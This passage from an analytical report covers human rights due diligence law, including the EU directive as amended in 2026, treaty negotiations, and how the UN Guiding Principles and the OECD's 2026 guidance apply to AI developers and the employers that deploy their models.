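The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted on 13 June 2024, was meant to replace this patchwork with one set of duties. Member states must write a directive into national law before it applies to companies. This one comes closer to the Guiding Principles than the German act does. It requires companies to build due diligence into their policies, identify and rank adverse impacts, act on them, monitor the results and report. They must also run a complaints procedure and remedy harm they cause, alone or jointly. The directive covers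 indirect suppliers, but on the customers' side it covers only distribution, transport and storage. It therefore excludes what buyers do with a product, although the Guiding Principles include harm directly linked to a company's products.

The Commission proposed changes in February 2025, before any company had to comply. A "stop-the-clock" directive that spring delayed the first deadlines by a year. *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, dated 24 February 2026, then made the substantive changes.

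| | 2024 text | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| National laws due | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages, 2027 to 2029 | All from 26 July 2029 |
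| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | National law decides |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Routine review of measures | Every year | Every five years |
| Last resort with a supplier | End the relationship if the harm is severe | Suspend the relationship |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Deleted |

The directive first requires companies to publish due diligence statements for financial years starting in 2030. The Parliament's negotiator, Jörgen Warborn, said that about 85 per cent of the companies originally covered would drop out, and stol.it's *EU-Parlament stimmt für schwächeres Lieferkettengesetz* cites estimates that some 1,500 remain. Together, these figures imply that about 10,000 companies were originally covered.

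Under the revised process, a company begins with a "scoping exercise", using reasonably available information to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then investigates those areas in depth. It may ask a supplier for information only where necessary, and if the supplier has fewer than 5,000 employees, only when it cannot reasonably get the information another way. For example, a retailer might learn from published reports that hand embroidery in one region often involves children, and would then have to look closely at its suppliers there, but it may never do so if nobody has written about the region.

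Under the directive's preamble, a company that takes appropriate measures and still misses an adverse impact has complied, and the authorities will not penalise it. For the purpose of fines, EU law thus treats due diligence as what Bonnitcha and McCorquodale call a standard of conduct. The directive ranks impacts by severity and likelihood together, while the Guiding Principles put severity first.

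The 2024 text required every member state to let victims claim damages from a company that intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end harm. The amendment deletes that rule and leaves each state to decide whether a company is liable for breaching its due diligence duties. If national law does make the company liable, victims must still receive full compensation. The amendment also drops the requirements that states let trade unions and other organisations sue on victims' behalf and that the EU liability rules apply even where foreign law governs the claim. The last change could matter most to workers outside Europe, because courts in the EU usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred.

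Much now depends on guidelines that the Commission has not yet issued. The amendment requires guidelines on the core due diligence process by 26 July 2027, and on matters such as sharing information and protecting people from retaliation a year later. The Commission opened a consultation on 12 June 2026 and hopes to publish in the first quarter of 2027, according to Agence Europe's *Due diligence* (2026). Linklaters' *EU CSDDD Commission consults on implementation guidelines* expects the Commission to release drafts before it formally adopts them. The employers' federation BusinessEurope, in *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D) Guidelines* (2026), asks for practical tools and help with conflicting laws. It also wants the guidelines aligned with existing international standards, as does the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB 2026), which argues that they should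 keep the directive anchored to the Guiding Principles.

### The arguments over narrowing

The preamble to the amendment justifies the narrowing by citing a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". It also argues that the very largest companies have the most influence over their value chains, the greatest impact and the most resources. Under the official case, smaller firms also needed protection, because large customers pass their duties on to them through questionnaires. In Germany, 17 trade associations want the national act suspended altogether because, according to Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg*, the amending bill would leave the due diligence and documentation duties in place.

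Some economists add that the laws may hurt the people they are meant to protect. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from a German business-funded research institute, warns that companies may stop buying from developing countries with opaque supply chains. It cites a 22 per cent fall in German goods imports from developing countries in 2023, the act's first year. But Germany's total imports also fell that year, by around a tenth, and this before-and-after comparison does not separate the act's effect from changes in prices or demand.

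Pressure also came from abroad. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) notes that the EU committed in its Turnberry trade deal with the United States to ensure that the directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information companies need to comply with the directive.

The obvious objection to narrowing is that a company's headcount is a poor measure of the harm it might cause, as the UN guide's example of the small minerals trader shows. Defenders of the higher thresholds can reply that 1,500 giant companies buy from a great many suppliers, so the share of supply chains covered may be much larger than 15 per cent. That is plausible, but this wider coverage doesn't help people harmed by a mid-sized importer. There was also a complaint about how the Commission had prepared its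 proposals, and in November 2025 the European Ombudsman found that shortcomings in the process amounted to maladministration.

Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges member states to introduce civil liability even though the EU no longer requires it, and to make sure that victims can pursue claims in European courts. Without an EU rule, member states could have up to 27 different rules on whether victims can sue. The official reason for deleting the EU rule is subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to its members what they can do well themselves. That reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the amendment, which extends the list of companies' due diligence duties that states may not vary, on the ground that differing national rules create uncertainty and cost.

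There is therefore a fairly good case for limiting questionnaires. The case for removing common liability is weak, because a damages rule places no demands on small suppliers.

### What compulsion changes, and the charge of paperwork

No study can yet measure how the EU directive affects workers, because the directive does not apply until 2029. The best measurements come from elsewhere, and their results are mixed.

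An American law of 2010 required listed companies to check whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours and, if so, to carry out due diligence on their source. Many buyers stopped buying from the region. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those in other villages, before and after the law. They estimated that the law raised the probability of infant death near the mines by at least 143 per cent, probably because families lost income and could afford less health care. The Congolese government also suspended mining in the area for about six months, so the estimate reflects more than companies' due diligence. It is still much better evidence that disengagement can do harm than the German import figure.

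Laura Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, found a better outcome when buyers stayed. Working with a group of 29 clothing companies, Boudreau randomly assigned some of 84 Bangladeshi factories to a programme that enforced a local legal requirement to have safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance improved, measures of safety improved slightly, and there was no sign that wages fell as a result. Because the factories were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that leverage can work, but it comes from a single programme with committed buyers and does not show the effect of a due diligence law.

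The congressional law and the factory programme differ mainly in what buyers did after they found a risk, and critics expect due diligence to fail at this same step. Ingrid Landau's *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Risk of Cosmetic Compliance* (2019) argued that companies may adopt policies, audits and reports without changing how they do business, and that regulators and courts may then accept these as proof of compliance. The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi is an earlier example. It was certified under SA8000, a well-known labour standard, in August 2012, and three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers.

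Defenders reply that this describes due diligence done badly, since a certificate alone would not satisfy Principle 20, on tracking results. They also argue that outsiders can test the paperwork if the law lets them. The La Poste judgment is a modest example, in which a union persuaded a court that the company's published plan was too vague. Under the EU directive, companies can still be liable in national law even if they use outside auditors or contract clauses.

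The reply is sound as far as the text goes, but it depends on someone having both the information and the power to challenge a company. Recent reforms have reduced both. Abolishing the German reports reduces paperwork, but it also removes documents that a union or journalist could have checked. The CorA-Netzwerk's *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026) opposes the German bill because it combines the loss of these reports with a drastic cut in sanctions. Businesses complain about the paperwork, and campaigners complain that it has little substance. These complaints partly describe the same problem, and a simpler law with real liability might have answered both.

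### The negotiations for a treaty

Some states never accepted that soft law and national statutes would be enough. Ecuador had called for binding measures in 2011, and in June 2014 it joined South Africa in proposing resolution 26/9, which created a working group to draft a binding treaty. The Human Rights Council adopted the resolution by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The United States and the Council's EU members voted against it.

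Unlike the 2003 Norms, the drafts would bind states, which would have to require due diligence from companies and provide for liability. The treaty would therefore spread Ruggie's process rather than replace it. The longest-running dispute is about which companies to cover. A footnote to the 2014 resolution limits the mandate to businesses with a transnational character and excludes local ones. Under a strict reading, the treaty would cover a foreign clothing brand but not the locally owned factory where the workers are hurt. Supporters of the footnote want to focus on the companies that most easily escape national courts.

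Progress has been slow. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) reports a significant political advance at the eleventh session, in October 2025, where 63 states took part. The chair, the Ecuadorian diplomat Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, announced that he intended to finish within two years, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026). Only 35 states attended the last preparatory meeting, in May 2026. They were still discussing the preamble and the definitions, and Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* describes them as divided.

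The treaty was still in draft when the twelfth session opened in Geneva on 12 October 2026. In Südwind's *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), two Austrian groups called on their government that day to end its silence and help shape the text. Under the chair's timetable, negotiators have until about October 2027 to finish the treaty. States would then have to ratify it, and the home states of many of the largest companies voted against starting the negotiations.

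## How due diligence came to be applied to AI companies

The Guiding Principles do not mention artificial intelligence, but UN bodies and the OECD now use them as a starting point for setting out AI companies' responsibilities to the people their systems affect. Ruggie had already used an example from the technology industry in 2008, when he discussed internet service providers and their users' privacy.

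Human rights due diligence was easy to apply to AI companies. It covers every company and every human right, so nobody had to decide whether a chatbot developer belonged to a covered industry. It applies even where national law doesn't address a problem, and almost no country had laws on AI when the first problems appeared. It also covers harm that customers do with a product, which matters because the developer of an AI system rarely makes the final decision about a loan or a job. A company has to reassess its impacts when its products change, and AI developers change theirs every few months. The UN had also already endorsed the process, whereas the main alternative in the late 2010s was the ethics principles that technology companies wrote for themselves and could change whenever they wanted.

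### From Facebook in Myanmar to the OECD guidance

An early test came in 2018, when Facebook hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its impact on human rights in Myanmar. By then the army's campaign against the Rohingya minority had driven more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. UN investigators had also found that people were spreading hatred on Facebook, where software decides which posts users see first. BSR based its method on the Guiding Principles and consulted about 60 people in Myanmar. It concluded that Facebook had become a way for people who wanted to spread hate and cause harm to do so. It recommended that the company adopt a human rights policy, enforce its content rules more strictly, and prepare for Myanmar's 2020 election. Facebook published the assessment in November 2018 and adopted a human rights policy in 2021.

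The assessment showed that the method could work for a digital platform, but it came after the worst of the violence. Principle 18 calls for an assessment before a company enters a market. The assessment also did not lead to remediation. When Rohingya refugees later asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project in their camps, it declined, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to harm owes a remedy, so the request would be for charity only if Facebook had not contributed to the harm.

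The UN human rights office set up its B-Tech project in 2019 to explain how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. B-Tech asks developers to consider how customers might misuse a product, and whether the business model itself causes harm, for instance by rewarding the collection of as much personal data as possible. In 2023 it published a survey of the risks that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) poses to ten groups of rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, work and the rights of the child. B-Tech expects developers and the companies that deploy their models each to carry out their own due diligence.

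The UN Working Group that the Human Rights Council created in 2011 focused its June 2025 report on governments and companies that buy and use AI. It asked businesses to carry out due diligence before they buy a system and for as long as they use it, and asked governments to regulate AI and to apply the same care to their own purchases.

The most detailed guidance comes from the OECD (2026), whose *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* follows the six steps of its 2018 guidance for all sectors. The OECD published it on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It suggests different measures for three groups, and a company can belong to more than one:

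- **Suppliers** of data, computing power or capital should find out which of their business partners develop AI and what kinds of system they are building.
- **Developers and operators** should keep a register of their systems, assess foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, consult the people affected, and consider releasing a system in stages. If severe harm is occurring, they should stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risk.
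- **Companies that use AI** should list all their uses, examine the risky ones, test the outputs where they can, and give affected workers information and a way to complain.

The guidance is voluntary, but the National Contact Points can draw on it when they handle complaints about companies. The OECD says the guidance fills gaps in other AI risk frameworks, which have less on consulting affected people and on remediation. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Australia's contact point (AusNCP) called the guidance the most comprehensive of its kind. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch welcomes the approach but regrets that the text fails to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment.

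The OECD gives examples of high-risk uses but avoids a fixed list of risks so that its guidance will not become outdated. Ruggie objected to short lists of rights for a similar reason. But without a fixed list, a company can more easily overlook a risk it would rather not find.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding but much narrower. It requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to the authorities. The duty was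 originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

Article 27 does not bind developers as such or require remediation. It also leaves out most private employers, even though the Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. An ordinary company that uses such software has other duties under the Act, such as arranging human oversight, but does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment.

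### A developer whose model screens job applicants

Suppose an employer uses an AI model to shortlist applicants from 500 men and 500 women who are equally well qualified, and the model selects 100 men and 60 women. At the men's rate, 100 women would have been shortlisted, so 40 women lost an interview because of their sex. The employer made the decision and caused the harm, while the developer's involvement depends on the facts.

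The OECD's closest example is a company that sells worker-monitoring software to a firm with a record of union-busting, which uses it to identify and fire union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked adequate safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely. In a variant, a university obtains the software to study productivity, then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not "substantially" facilitated that harm, because the stated purpose was harmless and the customer did not look risky.

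By the same reasoning, a developer that designs and sells a model for ranking job applicants without checking whether it treats men and women alike probably contributes to any resulting discrimination. It should correct the model and help provide a remedy, perhaps by paying for a new review of the rejected applications. The developer cannot use ignorance as an excuse, because unequal treatment is an obvious thing to test for in a hiring product.

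Suppose the developer offers a general-purpose model over the internet and forbids customers to use it for hiring without human review, but the employer secretly breaks the rule. The developer is probably only directly linked to the harm. It does not have to provide remediation, but it should use its leverage, which is considerable as long as the model runs on its own servers. It can warn the employer, change the model or cut off access.

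The developer may begin to contribute to the harm, however, if rejected applicants send it good evidence of the pattern and it keeps selling access without doing anything. The OECD reasons this way about a company that buys image labels from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm. The buyer is only directly linked to the harm at first, but over time it may come to contribute if it does nothing. The OECD does not say how long that takes, and a developer and a rejected applicant are likely to disagree about it.

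If the employer has instead downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version but cannot make the employer act on either. But if the developer knew about the bias when it released the model and said nothing, it contributed to the harm and still shares responsibility for the 40 lost interviews.

The employer cannot shift its responsibility to the developer in any of these cases. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that the employer remains responsible for how it deploys a system, but that dependence on a proprietary product can limit what the employer can inspect. An employer can still compare the shortlist with the pool of applicants, as in the example, without knowing how the model works.

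### What AI developers have published

Older technology companies have gone furthest in adopting the language of the Guiding Principles. Microsoft, Google and Meta have published human rights commitments, and Meta has issued regular human rights reports since 2022. Newer developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly publish reports on individual models, along with safety frameworks that set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take. These documents partly overlap with Principles 18 to 21, because they describe how a company assesses risks, acts on them and reports. They contain much less about consulting the people at risk or compensating anyone who is harmed.

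Outside reviews give only a partial picture of due diligence at AI companies. The OECD guidance cites a benchmark of 150 technology companies, of which 47 had published AI principles by 2023. Fourteen of the 47 did so after a group of investors pressed companies that had none. That count covers only policies, which are the first step in due diligence. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety and gave none of them better than a C+, but its index does not measure human rights due diligence.

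Developers also differ in how willing they are to answer questions. In May 2026 Amnesty International asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military uses of generative AI. OpenAI replied within a week, and Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published the correspondence. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to respond to allegations against them, put OpenAI's response rate at 15 per cent in mid-2026. A company that doesn't answer may still be doing careful work internally, but under Principle 21 it should be ready to explain that work.

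### Too many uses, and people who are hard to consult

The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers, each with its own purposes, and cannot study them all, whereas a clothing retailer can list most of its suppliers. The OECD recommends that developers begin where the risk of harm is most significant, as the Guiding Principles recommend for companies with too many suppliers. It suggests a short questionnaire for every new system and similar checks on sales, with closer study of anything that looks high-risk.

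Studying a model's human rights risks closely takes a lot of work. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025), for example, proposes a three-stage framework for testing model outputs, based on the Guiding Principles. An evaluator first chooses a task in which a model could plausibly harm people's rights, then designs measures of how grave, widespread and likely the harm is, and finally interprets the results for each right. The measures leave out whether anyone could repair the harm, because that depends on the organisation using the model, but the evaluator considers it in the last stage.

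Researchers gave five models 14 news articles related to Donald Trump's false claim, made in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They asked the models for headlines, using 12 versions of the instruction. Of the headlines, 53.3 per cent explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2 per cent cast doubt on it indirectly, and 18.5 per cent did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest share of headlines that did not correct the claim, at 13.8 per cent, and LLaMA 4 Maverick had the highest, at 24.8 per cent. But 72.8 per cent of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned the ethnic group concerned, the highest share of any model. The researchers therefore argued that a model can reduce the likelihood of harm while concentrating the remaining harm on a vulnerable group.

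The results are suggestive, but the scores are rough. Software sorted the headlines by keywords and agreed with human judges about 79 per cent of the time, so small differences between models may mean little. The category of uncorrected headlines also includes some that never repeat the claim, such as one about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population. The researchers rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although the models significantly amplified an article's political slant in only 3 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. They based this rating partly on how often the models added references to ethnicity, but did not measure how those references affected readers.

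All this work covered one task, one news story and one language. Raman and colleagues defend the narrow focus by arguing that the same error can do more harm in one setting than in another. A developer could not repeat the exercise for every use of its model, but it could for a few where mistakes are serious and it knows that customers use the model, such as hiring, credit and welfare decisions. This answers the objection well for foreseeable uses, but not for uses that nobody foresaw.

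AI might eventually do some of the assessment that due diligence requires. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on realistic scenarios about the right to water. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 34 to 58 per cent, and on questions with fixed answers they did worst at detecting breaches of human rights obligations. Newer models may do better, but these scores are too low for a company to leave the judgment to AI.

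Consultation is harder still. A mining company can meet the villagers who live near its mine, but rejected job applicants may live anywhere and may not know that a model was used to assess their applications. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to consult people about each one. It suggests holding broader discussions and applying the lessons to individual products, with specific consultation for high-risk uses. Trade unions and civil society groups can also speak for people the company cannot find. Consulting these groups is a reasonable substitute when a company is designing a system, but rejected applicants can't seek a remedy until they learn that AI was involved, so employers should tell applicants that they use it.

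### Released models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and run it. The developer can no longer cut off a harmful user or force an update. Licence terms may forbid some uses, but the OECD acknowledges that they are hard to enforce once people can download the whole model. It is also unclear whether a stranger who downloads a model for free has a "business relationship" with the developer, so even the duty to use leverage may not apply.

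The best reply is that because a developer loses leverage once it releases a model, it should begin due diligence early and assess the risks more carefully before release. The OECD describes a range of options between a closed model and a fully downloadable one, and suggests widening access gradually as evidence about the risks comes in. If a developer doubts that it can train a safe model at the planned size, it can train a smaller one first. But early due diligence only helps if the developer identifies the risks in time, because it cannot recall downloaded copies if it discovers a serious risk a year later.

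### Harm without identifiable victims

The Guiding Principles work best when a company can say whom it may harm. A complaint in December 2026 tests how far they apply when it cannot. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, and Leitmotiv, a European think tank, complained about OpenAI's contribution to climate change to the Special Procedures, the independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) dates the filing to 3 December, while Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026) dates it to 2 December. The recipients include the Working Group and the Special Rapporteur on climate change, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures*.

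The complainants ask the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities on climate change and what it must disclose. They argue that the company's emissions contribute to harming many rights, including the rights to life, food, water and health, and fault OpenAI for publishing neither its emissions nor a plan to reduce them. OpenAI responded that it works with partners that prioritise clean energy. The experts can write to the company and give their opinion, but they cannot order it to do anything. The complainants hope that a favourable opinion would strengthen later lawsuits.

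Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activities could add 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030. Bot Mutiny's figure of more than 127 million tons is probably the same estimate in US short tons. Nowak and van Veen (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, and Euronews' *Does AI breach human rights?* (2026) both compare the total with the combined annual emissions of Norway and Ireland, but the total covers five years. The average is about 23 million tonnes a year, roughly a fifth of the two countries' combined emissions and about 0.04 per cent of the world total. However, the estimate counts only grid electricity and omits the private gas plants that some data centres are building.

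OpenAI could argue that its share of emissions is too small to be the "substantial" contribution the OECD requires. The complainants could answer that if every emitter of this size were exempt, nobody would be responsible for much of the harm. The Guiding Principles do not settle this question. Even if OpenAI is only directly linked to the emissions, through the companies that run its data centres and supply their power, it should still use the considerable leverage it has over them as a large customer. Whether OpenAI contributes to the harm matters more for remediation, but it is hard to say who would be owed what.

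Catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, raise a similar problem. Nobody can consult the victims of an epidemic that has not happened. Tracking results, as Principle 20 requires, reveals little about a disaster that may occur once or never, and remediation would come too late for anyone it killed.

Defenders can reply that potential harm to the right to life falls within the Guiding Principles, and that the severity test puts irreparable harm first even when it is unlikely. The OECD lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among its examples of high-risk uses. It expects a developer facing both a rare, very severe risk and a common, milder one to monitor both and be able to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. The guidance therefore covers catastrophic risks, but it lets developers decide how much weight to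 give them and doesn't specify what level of danger should stop a release. Developers' own safety frameworks try to define such limits, so for these risks a company needs a framework to decide when to stop and due diligence to make it answer to people outside the company for that decision.
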